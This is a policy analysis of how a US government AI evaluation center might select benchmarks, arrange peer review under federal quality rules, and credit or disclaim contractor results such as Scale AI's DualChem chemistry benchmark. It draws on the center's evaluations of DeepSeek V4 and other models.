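The Center said that it had committed to its benchmark suite in advance and had not selected benchmarks by their results. This protects against picking the tests that made V4 look worst, but the evaluation does not include a dated plan that would let outsiders confirm it. The Center also knew from its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models were weakest in hacking and software. One chart sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside the ones from the Center's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags," so the Center seems to have chosen the tests in that chart by their results,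 even if it chose the suite beforehand. The full table gives a more balanced picture.

The Center reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it ran the model. A match is good evidence that the model was working properly, but much weaker evidence about the agent software, which the hacking and software tests use but GPQA-Diamond does not.

The Center disclosed in a footnote that V4's hacking score of 32% was imputed: it ran only some of the challenges and estimated the results of the rest statistically. The footnote does not give the number of challenges V4 attempted. The estimate also relies on the assumption that one ability explains all of a model's results, so it should not count as fully independent support for the overall score. Yet the Center cited it as one of three results to show that V4 did worse than DeepSeek had claimed.

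Outsiders cannot inspect the PortBench tasks, see which tasks each model solved, or recalculate the overall scores and their intervals. CAISI promised fuller descriptions of PortBench and of its statistical method. The task-by-task results would help more, and CAISI could publish them without revealing the questions by labeling each task with a code number. Researchers could then refit the scale, change the weights, and test whether V4 was really ahead of GPT-5.4 mini.

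The Center's own guidance is consistent with this. In January it released draft voluntary guidance for public comment on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, which aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. The Center's practice has also improved since May. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives an error margin for nearly every benchmark score, including the ones missing from the V4 table, and marks each benchmark as public or private. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI explained that the model's overall hacking score had a wider error margin because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

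### Critics of the method and the framing

Eric Hartford, who develops AI models with few built-in refusals, wrote the harshest criticism of the 2025 evaluation. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called it "a political hit piece disguised as science." He objected that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks, that the Center had not tested older American models or open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it had looked for Chinese bias but not American bias. He also argued that the report confused the risks of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with those of running a downloaded copy of the model, which does not.

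The criticism of private benchmarks is fair, but publishing the questions would soon make them useless for testing. He is also right that testing for only one government's narratives cannot show whether American models have a similar fault. The complaint about open models is only partly right, because the comparison included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. With more such models, the Center could have shown how much of the security gap was specific to DeepSeek and how much was common to open models.

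His point about data is a fair warning to readers but does not undermine the main security results. A model that is easy to hijack is a risk even when it runs on a company's own computers. NIST's announcement also did not claim that the models contained spyware or back doors.

The announcement's framing is harder to defend. NIST's guidelines require an unbiased presentation, but the announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary's statement that "American AI dominates" before it set out the detailed findings. The quote gives readers a reason to suspect the choice of tests and comparisons, though it does not make the scores wrong. The V4 evaluation has no such statement, and it includes a cost result that favors DeepSeek, which counts against the idea that the Center publishes only bad news about Chinese models.

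*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a survey of new open models, described the result of CAISI's V4 evaluation as a growing gap. CAISI wrote only that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months. The trend lines in its May chart could support either description, and CAISI did not report how uncertain their slopes were. In July it added 95% bands around the lines, which make it easier to judge whether a gap is widening.

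NIST does not appear to have replied publicly to Hartford.

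## Arranging peer review of an AI evaluation

Hartford's criticisms of the DeepSeek report came after publication, when the Center could no longer change its tests. Peer review gets such criticism earlier, from specialists who had no part in the work. The Peer Review Bulletin requires peer review for influential scientific information and adds more steps for highly influential assessments. NIST posts no review plans because it maintains that it publishes nothing influential, so the Center would have to design a procedure or borrow one from another agency.

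### A review the Center could copy

Like NIST, the US Geological Survey (USGS) is a science agency with no regulatory power, but it does treat some of its work as influential. Its peer review agenda, updated in March 2026, has about 90 entries, 17 of them for highly influential assessments. All but four have a plan and a summary of the finished review.

One of the 17 assesses how much electricity the Great Basin could get from enhanced geothermal systems, which extract heat from hot rock that fluids do not easily flow through. USGS planned the review for March and April 2025. It expected to choose two reviewers itself and wanted them to know geothermal systems, the geology of the United States and the agency's method of assessing energy resources. It offered no opportunity for public comment.

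USGS's *Peer Review Summary Document* (2025) is dated April 10, so the review took less than six weeks even if it began on March 1. The assessment was public by May 27, and Casey reported its main result in *Enhanced geothermal systems in Great Basin could supply 10% of US electricity*. USGS still calls that result provisional in its published fact sheet, *Enhanced Geothermal Systems Electric-Resource Assessment for the Great Basin, Southwestern United States* (2025). The Center often calls its own findings preliminary, but that is no reason to skip peer review.

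The Center could use the same short plan and a summary with the same headings: the reviewers' expertise, the charge (the written instructions to them), their comments and the agency's response. But it should add the reviewers' names and employers, which the bulletin also requires agencies to disclose. The geothermal summary describes its first expert only as "Reviewer #1," with a doctorate in hydrogeology and 38 years of experience.

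### What the bulletin requires

The bulletin leaves agencies a lot of freedom over ordinary influential information and much less over highly influential assessments.

| Step | Influential information | Added for a highly influential assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Post it online and let the public comment on it | Nothing |
| Reviewers | Experts who took no part in the work, screened for conflicts of interest | No scientists from the sponsoring agency, with one rare exception; no repeated use of a reviewer unless essential |
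| Evidence | Tell reviewers which federal quality standards apply | Give them enough information to understand the data, methods and assumptions |
| Public participation | Optional | Release the draft for comment and hold a public meeting, if feasible and appropriate |
| Review report | Publish it with reviewers' names and affiliations, any charge and any response | Include the charge and each reviewer's credentials |
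| Response | Consider the comments; a written reply is optional | Publish a written reply with reasons |

An agency that uses influential information to support a regulation must also certify in the regulation's official record that it followed the bulletin. The Center writes no regulations, so it has nothing to certify when it publishes a score. But if another agency based a regulation on the score, that agency would need the Center's review records for its own certification.

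### Posting the plan

The plan identifies the report and a contact person, and states whether the agency expects the report to be influential or highly influential. It also gives the timing and type of review, the rough number of reviewers, and the expertise they need. The public must be able to see who will choose the reviewers, whether outsiders can nominate them, and whether the draft will be open for comment. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Peer Review Agenda* has links through which anyone can comment on a plan.

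NOAA, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, asks its offices about every six months which influential products they expect to release within the next year. That schedule is too slow for AI models, because the Center may not know in January which model it will test in April. The Center could post one agenda entry for a series, such as evaluations of advanced open-weight models, and add each model when testing starts. OMB encourages agencies to update their agendas more often than every six months when the information is important.

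### Writing the charge

The agency should write the charge before it selects the reviewers, so that the questions determine which experts it needs. OMB advises agencies to ask specific technical questions and also invite a broad evaluation of the whole product. For the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, the Center could have asked:

- Do the published scores follow from the stored answers?
- Did each model get suitable instructions, tools and token budgets?
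- Would the eight-month lag change much with other benchmarks or weights?
- Do the margins of error cover the main sources of uncertainty?
- Does the evidence support the claim that V4 is more cost efficient than similar models?

The charge should also cover how each uncertainty affects the conclusions. It should not cover whether federal agencies ought to ban DeepSeek, because the bulletin leaves policy to the government. Reviewers may still raise technical objections, such as that a test of hacking skill does not support a general statement about national security.

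USGS's *Fundamental Science Practices* requires staff to tell reviewers in the written charge that the information is influential. This rule is useful for AI evaluations, since a reviewer who knows that companies may drop a model because of the report will probably read it more carefully than an ordinary manuscript.

### Choosing the reviewers

The Center should choose reviewers first for their expertise. The review of a broad AI evaluation needs at least a statistician, someone who has built tests for AI agents and a specialist in the main subject, such as cybersecurity. The reviewers should also differ in their scientific views. The Center might pair someone who thinks private benchmarks are essential with someone who distrusts them. OMB says that balance refers to scientific perspectives, so the Center would not need a DeepSeek representative to offset one from an American company.

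The developer can still help without acting as a reviewer. The Center could send it the relevant pages for a factual check, and the developer might notice that the testers used the wrong settings. EPA similarly distinguishes public comment, which is open to all issues, from peer review, in which independent experts answer specified technical questions.

#### Ties to AI companies

Agencies must adopt or adapt the National Academy of Sciences' conflict policy for reviewers from outside government. The Academy defines a conflict as an interest that could impair a reviewer's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. The risk of unfair advantage matters a good deal in AI because a scientist at a rival developer might judge the report fairly but learn the private test questions while reviewing it.

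Few people both know the subject well and have no ties at all. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessment organizations as small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes, however, that evaluators without a relationship with AI labs often can't get full access to models. These evaluators may therefore have less practical experience with the newest systems.

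Peer reviewers have an easier task than evaluators because they mostly need the Center's records, not their own access to the model. Statisticians and exam researchers who have never worked with an AI lab can therefore do the review. Their knowledge applies directly to the Center's scale, which uses a method from exam research.

Federally funded research centers are another source of reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists wants such centers to assess frontier models and names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute among the candidates. The centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, but they can still have ties to the tests. For example, Carnegie Mellon researchers developed ExploitBench, so a reviewer from the institute should disclose that connection when a report relies on ExploitBench.

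The bulletin allows reviewers with some ties. If an agency needs someone with a conflict, OMB advises it to consider disclosing the conflict publicly, and the agency must warn the reviewer about any such disclosure when recruiting them. A small past consulting fee from Google would be tolerable in a review of a Chinese model if the Center disclosed it, but current employment at a company in the comparison would not be.

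#### Ties to the Center

At a minimum, a reviewer must not have helped produce the report. NIST scientists outside the Center could therefore review ordinary influential information, although OMB says reviewers generally come from outside the agency.

For highly influential assessments, the bulletin bars the sponsoring agency's own scientists from serving as reviewers, apart from people it employs only to do the review. The only other exception is for a leading government scientist who has essential expertise and works for a different agency in the same department. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Commerce would have to personally approve that choice before the appointment. A scientist from another department, such as Energy, would not need the exception.

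Scientists whom the agency funds are harder to classify. OMB generally accepts them as reviewers if they won competitive, peer-reviewed grants for projects they proposed themselves, because the agency has limited influence over such work. Consulting for the agency, working for it under contract, or designing a study with it raises more doubt. A researcher who built a benchmark with the Center under a research agreement would be a poor choice even for a report that did not use the benchmark.

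According to the Congressional Research Service, OMB's first draft excluded people with research grants from the agency, but OMB dropped that provision in 2004. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, still asks for reviewers without any grant funding from the responsible office that could affect their decisions, in its statement *Championing Balanced Rigorous Peer Review Stakeholder Engagement Processes*. That standard would avoid some questions about reviewers' independence, but in a field this small it could also exclude many of the best university researchers.

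### Letting a contractor run the review

An agency may hire an independent organization to choose the reviewers and manage their work. This can make the review more credible, because the Center's staff would not be choosing their own reviewers. It also saves staff time.

A contractor that produced part of the report should not arrange its peer review. The bulletin directly bars people who worked on the report from reviewing it, and a firm that chose the reviewers of its own tests would hardly be independent. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement in which the government creates benchmarks and independent entities do the technical testing. Scale may be independent of the developers in that role, but it would not be an independent reviewer of a government report based on its own tests.

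The firms with NIST agreements for chemical and biological testing have a conflict of interest in reviewing each other's work, because they can compete for the same orders. If Signature Science reviewed a test that SecureBio designed, it might be harsh to improve its chances of winning the next order, or lenient in the hope of a favor later, even though it took no part in the work. A university panel or a professional society would be a safer choice.

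EPA tightened its rules for contractor-run reviews in March 2013. It now lets the public comment on the proposed panel members for these reviews, which could reveal a consulting tie that the contractor missed. NIST could also adapt material from EPA's Peer Review Handbook, which includes sample charges, statements of work for contractors and memoranda on conflicts of interest (EPA, 2015).

### Giving reviewers the evidence

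OMB notes that journal reviewers often do not see the underlying data or models. For a highly influential assessment, the agency must give reviewers enough information to understand the data, the analysis and the assumptions. The bulletin does not explicitly require this for ordinary influential information, but a reviewer who sees only a table of AI scores can assess little beyond the writing.

The Center could give reviewers the stored answers, the grading code and a sample of full transcripts. It could remove the models' names from some of the answers, so that reviewers regrade them without knowing which company made the model. White House guidance on Gold Standard Science recommends double-blind review "where appropriate." Reviewers would easily recognize a report by the Center, but hiding the model names would still provide some of the benefit of blinding.

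Secret material needs more care because peer review adds people who could leak it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers want to protect their systems and evaluators want to protect their unpublished test sets. The bulletin requires agencies to respect confidential business information and intellectual property during the review, so the Center might let reviewers inspect the test questions on the Center's computers without keeping copies.

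Every draft needs a disclaimer saying that the agency is distributing it only for peer review and that it does not represent the agency's position. With the disclaimer, sending the draft to reviewers does not count as dissemination under the bulletin. If the draft is highly relevant to a particular policy or regulatory decision, OMB wants the disclaimer on every page. A leaked draft could still affect a company's reputation, which is another reason to keep the group of reviewers small.

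### Publishing the comments and responding to them

The reviewers write a report on what they examined and concluded. The agency can publish each reviewer's comments in full or a summary of the group's views, including any dissent. It must name the reviewers, but it need not reveal who made which comment. Leaving comments unattributed lets a university researcher criticize the Center, or an AI company, somewhat more freely.

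OMB expects officials to consider every reviewer comment and then make the final decision themselves. For a highly influential assessment, they must explain in writing whether they agree with the reviewers, what they changed and why the changes are sufficient. This response can be short. USGS, for example, took one paragraph to report that it had reorganized the text of a national landslide strategy as the reviewers suggested, added a table of goals and a figure, and clarified several points.

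The Center should respond to reviewers in writing even when the bulletin does not require it. If a reviewer objected to the cost comparison and the Center kept it, readers would want to know why. The record would also help if a developer later challenged the report, since formal outside review creates a presumption that the report is objective.

### A timetable for a 30-page evaluation

OMB does not set a standard length for peer review, so the times below are rough estimates for a 30-page evaluation. In a letter review, three experts each spend about 15 hours on the draft and send separate comments. In the full review, a panel meets and the public can comment on the draft at the same time.

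| Stage | Letter review, prepared in advance | Letter review, from scratch | Full review, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the plan, take comments on it and write the charge | Already done | 14 days | 14 days |
| Find and screen reviewers, sign confidentiality terms | Already done | 21 days | 28 days |
| Review the draft | 10 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| Recheck results, revise and respond | 8 days | 8 days | 21 days |
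| Approve and publish | 3 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| Total | 21 days | 56 days | 100 days |

Preparation makes the largest difference to a letter review. The Center could keep a pool of a dozen reviewers whose finances it has already checked, and use three for each report. Each person would review about one report in four, which would partly provide the rotation OMB wants. The Center would still have to ask about new conflicts each time, because a reviewer may have taken a consulting job since the last report.

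These differences would have mattered for the assessment of GLM-5.2. The Center published it on July 17, 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14. If the Center had instead sent the same draft to reviewers on July 17, a prepared letter review would have ended on August 7, a week before GLM-5.3 came out. A letter review arranged from scratch would have ended on September 11, four weeks after the release, and the full review on October 25.

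A report is most useful while buyers are deciding. It still has some value after a new version of the model comes out, because companies may keep using the old one for months, especially if they run it on their own computers.

#### Fitting the review into 30 days of early access

The White House's 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, counts the 30 days of voluntary early access back from the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners." Public release may come later, so the 30 days limit early testing more than they limit peer review.

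Suppose the Center took part in this testing and planned to publish an unclassified report. If it spent 14 days on tests and five on writing, the draft would be ready at the end of day 19. A prepared letter review would end on day 40, ten days after the access period. The reviewers' comments would arrive on day 29, leaving one day of access to rerun a faulty test, though the reviewers could keep working from the stored answers after that.

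The Center could improve the review by having the reviewers approve the test plan before day 1 and sending them the results on day 15, before it finishes the text. They would return their comments by the end of day 24, leaving six days for new runs, and could read the finished text afterward. OMB recommends early review so that the agency can correct problems before it invests in the analysis.

Other agreements may give the Center more time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access before and after public release. Under such terms, the Center could rerun a test for a reviewer after release if the developer still offered the same version of the model.

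### Exemptions for urgent or secret findings

Suppose the Center finds that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and it wants to warn the public. Several of the bulletin's exemptions might apply.

The national security exemption covers certain information when peer review "would interfere with the need for secrecy or promptness," so a sensitive subject alone is not enough. The Center could use the exemption if sending the draft to reviewers might expose a dangerous method, or if a delay would leave people unprotected. It would have a weaker case for exempting a comparison of several models' hacking scores that it planned to post online, particularly if reviewers with security clearances were available.

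Even when the exemption applies, the Center could arrange a confidential review and later publish an account of it. This would address part of the Cato Institute's (2026) complaint about the government's unpublished testing framework, which is that independent scholars cannot verify the process and nobody knows who the evaluators are.

Another exemption covers health and safety information that the agency considers time-sensitive. OMB's example is a finding based mainly on a recent clinical trial whose design had adequate peer review before the trial began. The pathogen warning fits the exemption well because it concerns public health, and it would fit better if experts had reviewed the Center's test plan in advance. A warning that a model can shut down hospital computers could also qualify on safety grounds. A report that one model writes worse software than another could not qualify, even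 if the Center wanted to publish it quickly.

The exemption for routine statistics covers regular releases, such as unemployment rates, from federal statistical agencies. NIST is not a statistical agency, so even a monthly table of AI scores would not qualify. An exemption for licensing and permit decisions is also unlikely to apply, since the executive order does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

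If no exemption applies, the agency head can waive or defer peer review for a compelling reason. OMB expects waivers to be rare and prefers deferral when an agency faces an unavoidable deadline. After a deferral, the agency must arrange the review as soon as practicable. It should list the deferral on its agenda and must report the length of the delay to OMB in its annual summary.

For most capability warnings, deferring peer review would be better than waiving it. The Center could publish a short warning marked as preliminary and send the full analysis to reviewers the same day. Before repeating the finding in a longer report, it would need to consider peer review again, because an exemption for one release does not automatically cover the next.

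The landslide at Barry Arm, Alaska, shows why the later review matters. In 2020, researchers estimated how large a tsunami its collapse could cause. USGS then published *Preliminary assessment of the wave generating potential from landslides at Barry Arm* (Barnhart, Jones and colleagues, 2021), which it had peer reviewed as influential information. USGS's *New model of the Barry Arm landslide in Alaska* (2022) put the potential wave heights at about 2 meters, much lower than the first estimates. People near the fjord benefited from the early warning, but they also needed the better estimate.

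### Journals, internal review and the National Academies

An agency need not repeat an adequate peer review, but OMB does not accept journal publication alone as sufficient. Journals vary widely in how rigorously they review papers, and their reviewers may not have considered the question that matters to the agency. For example, a journal might have reviewed the paper introducing a benchmark without anyone checking how the Center later ran that benchmark on GLM-5.2.

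NIST's Editorial Review Board checks that manuscripts are clear and unbiased, that the data support the conclusions and that the figures are correct. These checks could catch many errors before outsiders see a draft. USGS does something similar for influential products. Before it sends one to any outside organization for further review, it requires at least two reviews that it arranges itself, plus checks by a supervisor and the author's science center.

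NIST could count the board's approval as the required peer review only if the reviewers met the bulletin's standards for expertise and independence and NIST published their names and report. For a highly influential assessment, the board normally could not provide the required review because of the bar on agency scientists.

NIST could avoid that bar by getting approval for an alternative procedure. The Administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the OMB office that oversees the quality rules, can approve one in consultation with the White House science office. This option suits NIST especially well because OMB's example is a large science agency with diverse research and few regulatory duties, such as the National Institutes of Health. One part of such an agency could review another part's work if the agency head confirmed in writing that the reviewers had no role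 in the work and no management or policy responsibility. NIST could propose that its statisticians and computer scientists review the Center's reports. One approval can cover a group of reports, so NIST would need to ask only once.

The National Academies are the most authoritative alternative. An agency can rely on the main findings of one of their reports or commission them to review its own draft. Their studies often take a year or more, far too long for a report on a single model. The Academies would be better suited to reviewing the Center's methods, such as its ability scale or its way of measuring how much a model helps a novice.

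### The dispute over delay

Complaints that peer review is slow predate AI testing. The Congressional Research Service records concerns that peer review would take money from other work and further slow an already "ossified" rulemaking process. Some critics suspected that delay was the main purpose.

The complaint is stronger for AI because, while the Center waits for reviewers, a developer can advertise its own scores without any outside check, and companies may build products on a model that is easy to hijack. The Center is also small, so it has few people to spare for plans, conflict forms and written responses.

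But most of this delay comes from procedures the bulletin does not require. The bulletin allows letter reviews and lets the agency weigh the benefits of more checking against the cost. The 2025 White House guidance also directs agencies to use streamlined approaches and avoid excessive bureaucracy. At $200 an hour, three reviewers working 15 hours each would cost $9,000. The Center's own staff time would probably cost more, but neither expense looks prohibitive for a report that might steer companies away from a product.

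A quick review could also have caught some faults. A statistician would probably have asked why the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation had no margins of error, or what the ± signs in the GLM-5.2 table meant. Neither question requires a panel or a public meeting. A reviewer would be much less likely to find a hidden bug in the software that ran the hacking tests, and three people with 15 hours each could not check every benchmark in a long report.

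The objection therefore has much more force against a 100-day review of every new model than against a 21-day letter review. The Center could reserve the full procedure for new methods and its broadest assessments. Once reviewers had approved a method, later reports that used it could focus on what had changed, such as the model, the settings and any new benchmark. If a later report was highly influential, the Center would still need outside reviewers and a written response, but the reviewers would have less to examine.

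## Crediting, endorsing or disclaiming contractor results

After peer review, the Center has to decide whose name goes on the result. That choice affects who must answer for it, and sometimes whether the Center needed the peer review. It can also mislead readers by hiding a contractor's part in a government finding or by making a company's finding look like the government's.

### Five ways to publish outside work

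The Center can **publish the finding as its own and name the contractor**. NIST's instructions for its technical series require every report to have the Commerce Department's seal and the NIST logo, which together mark it as an "official agency publication." They also require a disclaimer, but the sections for acknowledgments and author contributions are optional. A report can therefore meet these requirements without showing who ran the test. The Center could fix this with one sentence, such as this one for the earlier example of a trial graded by Deloitte: "Deloitte graded the plans under contract; NIST staff regraded a sample and are responsible for the conclusions."

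**Joint authorship** suits work that two bodies did together. The Center and UK AISI used it for their Kimi K3 evaluation and presented the findings as shared. Their first joint evaluation, released in November 2024 and covering Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, specified which institute had run which tests. Specifying this is better for anyone who wants to challenge a number, because only the American institute is subject to the US quality rules and each institute holds its own records.

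A company can be a joint author too. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), the agency's template for CRADAs, lets the partner claim copyright in the "identifiable portions" of a joint publication that the partner's team wrote. Work by NIST employees has no copyright in the United States. The co-authors may therefore have to work out who wrote what, and could easily tell readers.

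NIST also has a series for contractor reports, called Grant/Contract Reports. It publishes work that outsiders did under a grant or contract, when the project officer decides that a report has "sufficient technical merit" to release. Past reports cover how voters check their ballots and the state of computational wind engineering. An older NIST template has a title page with "Prepared for" above the agency's name and "By" above the authors' names. The disclaimer gives the contract number, followed by a statement that the contents "do not necessarily reflect the views or policies" of NIST. NASA has a similar series for the findings of its contractors and grantees.

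The series would suit a promising new AI test that the Center has not fully checked. If the test holds up, the project officer can recommend moving the report into a formal NIST series. The existing series include NIST AI 700, for AI evaluation reports, and NIST AI 800, for documents from the AI Safety Institute.

The partner can also publish alone. According to NIST's summary of its award terms, the Commerce Department supplies a disclaimer for grant recipients' publications, stating that the findings "do not necessarily reflect the views" of the NIST unit or the department. The CRADA template has no such disclaimer, but it does require a partner that copyrights a publication to acknowledge NIST's "scientific and technical contributions."

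A disclaimer can protect the contractor's independence as well as the agency. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology Physical Measurement Laboratory* (2025) reviews NIST's own work. NIST paid for the review and posted it on its website. The front matter gives the contract number, followed by a disclaimer about the opinions and findings. Readers can see that NIST was the customer and that the judgments come from the Academies.

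Finally, the Center can **cite the work with a disclaimer** in its own publication. For example, it could write, "Scale AI reports that the best model answered about 67% of its questions correctly. NIST has not verified this figure." If Center staff have recalculated the score, they should say so instead of including the second sentence.

### What a disclaimer does

NIST uses two kinds of disclaimer, and only one of them affects whether the quality rules apply.

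Under NIST's standard product disclaimer, naming a product does not imply "recommendation or endorsement" or that the product is "necessarily the best available for the purpose." Authors may vary the wording, but NIST's lawyers have ruled that every element must be included, and the disclaimer must make sense in context. Other agencies use similar language. The *ITS Publications Handbook* (2014) from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, adds that the products it names are not "in any way superior to or more noteworthy than" others. The US Geological Survey says in one sentence that it uses trade names only for description and does not endorse the products.

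This wording works well for a microscope in a chemistry paper, and in an AI evaluation it works for the tools, such as the cloud service that hosted a model or the software that graded the answers. It makes much less sense for the models under test, because the Center compares them to find out which is better. The Center cannot rank GPT-5.5 above DeepSeek V4 on hacking and then disclaim any view about which is better at hacking. It can still decline to recommend GPT-5.5, since a buyer may care more about price or privacy, but it should limit the disclaimer to that point.

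NIST's other rules about products have the same difficulty. NIST tells its authors that it evaluates commercial products only under a formal agreement. The Center apparently tested the DeepSeek models on instructions from the White House, without an agreement with their developer. NIST seems to have written the rule with instrument makers in mind. It should probably add an exception for AI evaluations rather than leave authors to ignore the rule.

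A general notice covers whatever the Center posts online. NIST's *Copyrights & Disclaimers* applies the notice to any mention of commercial products, and NIST states elsewhere on its site that such mentions are "for information only." These statements do not exempt a finding from the quality rules, so NIST is still fully responsible for a model's score even if it declines to endorse the model.

The disclaimer with legal consequences is the views disclaimer, which tells readers that the findings belong to the authors and may not be the agency's. The Peer Review Bulletin covers a product only if it represents "an official view" of one or more agencies, and OMB expressly excludes research by government-funded scientists that is not presented as the agency's view. OMB requires the disclaimer when a federal employee publishes influential work that is not presented as the agency's view, but only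 advises it for outsiders with government funding.

A contractor's result can therefore be important enough to need peer review if NIST presents it as its own finding, but need none if it is presented as the contractor's. The exclusion is useful because, without it, a university researcher with a federal grant might need government-run peer review before publishing a paper, and the agency would gain a say over research it had promised to leave alone. But it also gives an agency short of time a reason to attribute a result to someone else.

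The disclaimer has less effect under NIST's own quality guidelines, because their exclusion for outsiders' documents ends once NIST disseminates the documents itself. The exclusion for opinions does not apply either, since a measured score is not an opinion, even when an outsider measured it. For the same reason, NIST's sample disclaimer for outside authors is a poor fit. It describes the publication as "intended to capture external perspectives," which suits a workshop better than a set of 600 graded answers.

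If a contract lets the Center approve a contractor's report before release, the Center has sponsored the release. A disclaimer in the report about whose views it expresses does not change this.

Reports in NIST's contractor report series carry the seal and logo of an official publication, along with a notice that NIST may not agree with them. The notice should normally keep a report outside the Peer Review Bulletin. It would not exempt the report from NIST's own guidelines, because NIST chose to release the report and publishes it. NIST would have to rely on its exemption for fundamental research communications, which is a weak argument for a test of a commercial product.

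### Relying on a disclaimed result

An agency that disclaims an outside report is still responsible for how it uses the report. The Peer Review Bulletin applies to an outside study if the agency plans an influential dissemination of it. OMB's example is an agency that relies on a study to conclude that some behavior causes a disease. Announcing that conclusion is enough for the Bulletin to apply, even if the agency doesn't reprint the study or put its name on it.

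To see the difference, suppose the Center wants to use the DualChem result that the best model was about 67% accurate.

| What the Center does | What probably follows |
|---|---|
| Links to Scale's page | NIST has disseminated nothing |
| Attributes the figure to Scale and states that it has not checked it | NIST must quote Scale accurately but does not answer for the score |
| States as fact that the best models answer two-thirds of such questions correctly | NIST has adopted the figure, and its quality guidelines apply |
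| Publishes a conclusion that these models raise the risk of a chemical attack, based mainly on the figure | NIST's guidelines apply, and the Center needs peer review first if the conclusion is influential |
| Uses the figure in an internal decision and publishes nothing | No peer review, but the figure must still be of known quality |

The last row shows the main gap in the rules. An agency could reject a model for its own use because of a disclaimed score, keep its reasons private, and never have the score peer reviewed. NIST's third-party rule would still require its staff to know how good the score was, but the developer would have no published finding to challenge.

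The bulletin's definition of dissemination excludes press releases, so a quote from the Commerce Secretary would not by itself trigger peer review, but it could undermine a disclaimer. Suppose the Center posts a contractor's report with a notice that NIST may not share the contractor's views, and the next day the Secretary announces that "our testing" has shown a Chinese model to be dangerous. The department would then be presenting the result as the government's, and NIST could hardly insist that the report was only the contractor's opinion. It would also be too late for peer review, which has to come before dissemination.

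The Center can honestly disclaim a contractor's result at first and rely on it later. It can release the report as the contractor's work, check the records, arrange whatever review the result needs, and then adopt the result in a report of its own. It can't reasonably rely on the result while using the disclaimer as the reason for not checking it.

### The DualChem case

DualChem is the clearest example so far of a partner publishing alone. Fenkell told FedScoop that the partnership began with Scale's contacts with the AI Safety Institute. He said Scale knew how to build evaluations, and the government understood the risks and could bring the right people together. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The two sides signed the CRADA in February 2025, and Scale published the benchmark and a research paper on October 28, 2026.

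*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) gives Scale's account of who did what. Scale contributed its "evaluation expertise." The Center and other government specialists "informed the scope and question taxonomy," meaning the subjects the test covers and the categories its questions fall into. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and Scale ran more than 30 models on them.

Each of the 600 questions could come from a legitimate chemist or from someone with bad intentions. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesize a protein, a process that could produce a good material or a bad one. She expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

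Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a language model and about 48% with one. This is the result most likely to interest a policymaker, and it needs careful wording. Sehwag told FedScoop that Scale wanted to know how much help "a novice" could get, but somebody with a chemistry degree is not a novice in the usual sense. The announcement also doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error. If the Center repeated the 16-point gain in its own report, NIST's rule on third-party information would require it to disclose who the participants were and how uncertain the gain is.

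In its 2025 announcement of the partnership, Scale AI described a system in which the government would create benchmarks and independent bodies would run the tests. For DualChem, however, Scale's side did most of both jobs, and the government advised on the design. This is not improper, but a reader who remembers the 2025 description could easily think the government wrote the questions.

The CRADA template suggests that DualChem is not a government finding. Each side gets 30 days to review the other's planned publication, but only to prevent accidental disclosure of confidential information or unpatented inventions, which is much weaker than a right to approve the findings. The template also describes the parties as independent and "not as agents of each other." A challenger could cite the clause that makes NIST the supervising agency "both administratively and scientifically," but supervising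 research is different from deciding whether to publish it. If Scale's agreement follows the template, NIST did not sponsor the release and the quality rules do not cover it. The parties can change the standard terms in an appendix, so the signed agreement would settle the question.

Fenkell seems to agree about who is responsible, since he told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis." The template would give the Center much of what it needs for that analysis. The two sides agree to exchange all the data they produce under the agreement, and each may use it for its own purposes. Scale could mark some of its material as proprietary, which would limit what the Center could show others but would not stop the Center from using it for the joint research.

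Scale, though, has already done some of the analysis. Sehwag concludes that safety methods based on refusals "alone may be insufficient" for dual-use questions, and suggests that assessments like DualChem can help policymakers and procurement teams. Those conclusions are reasonable given the results, but they are Scale's. Until the Center publishes an analysis, a news story that describes DualChem as a government test of chemical risk credits the government with a judgment it may not have made.

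Scale's announcement has no disclaimer about the government's views. OMB's advice about disclaimers covers government-funded research, and a CRADA partner gets no federal money, so it does not clearly apply. A short credit line would still have helped: "Scale AI wrote the questions, tested the models and is responsible for the results. The Center chose the subject and advised on the scope. This is not an official finding of the Center or NIST."

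### Using NIST's name

Companies have a commercial interest in being associated with NIST because of its reputation for accuracy and impartiality. The CRADA template therefore bars each party from using the other's name on any related "advertisement, product or service," and from implying that the agreement is an endorsement.

A federal regulation applies a similar rule to customers who send NIST an instrument to calibrate or test. *Use of results or reports*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bars any reference to NIST "in any advertising or sales promotion" that would imply that NIST approves, recommends or endorses a product. It also bars such references in advertising meant to sell a product because of NIST's test results. A customer may truthfully state that NIST has calibrated its equipment. The results apply only to the item tested, at the time of the test, and the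 customer must not suggest that they cover similar items.

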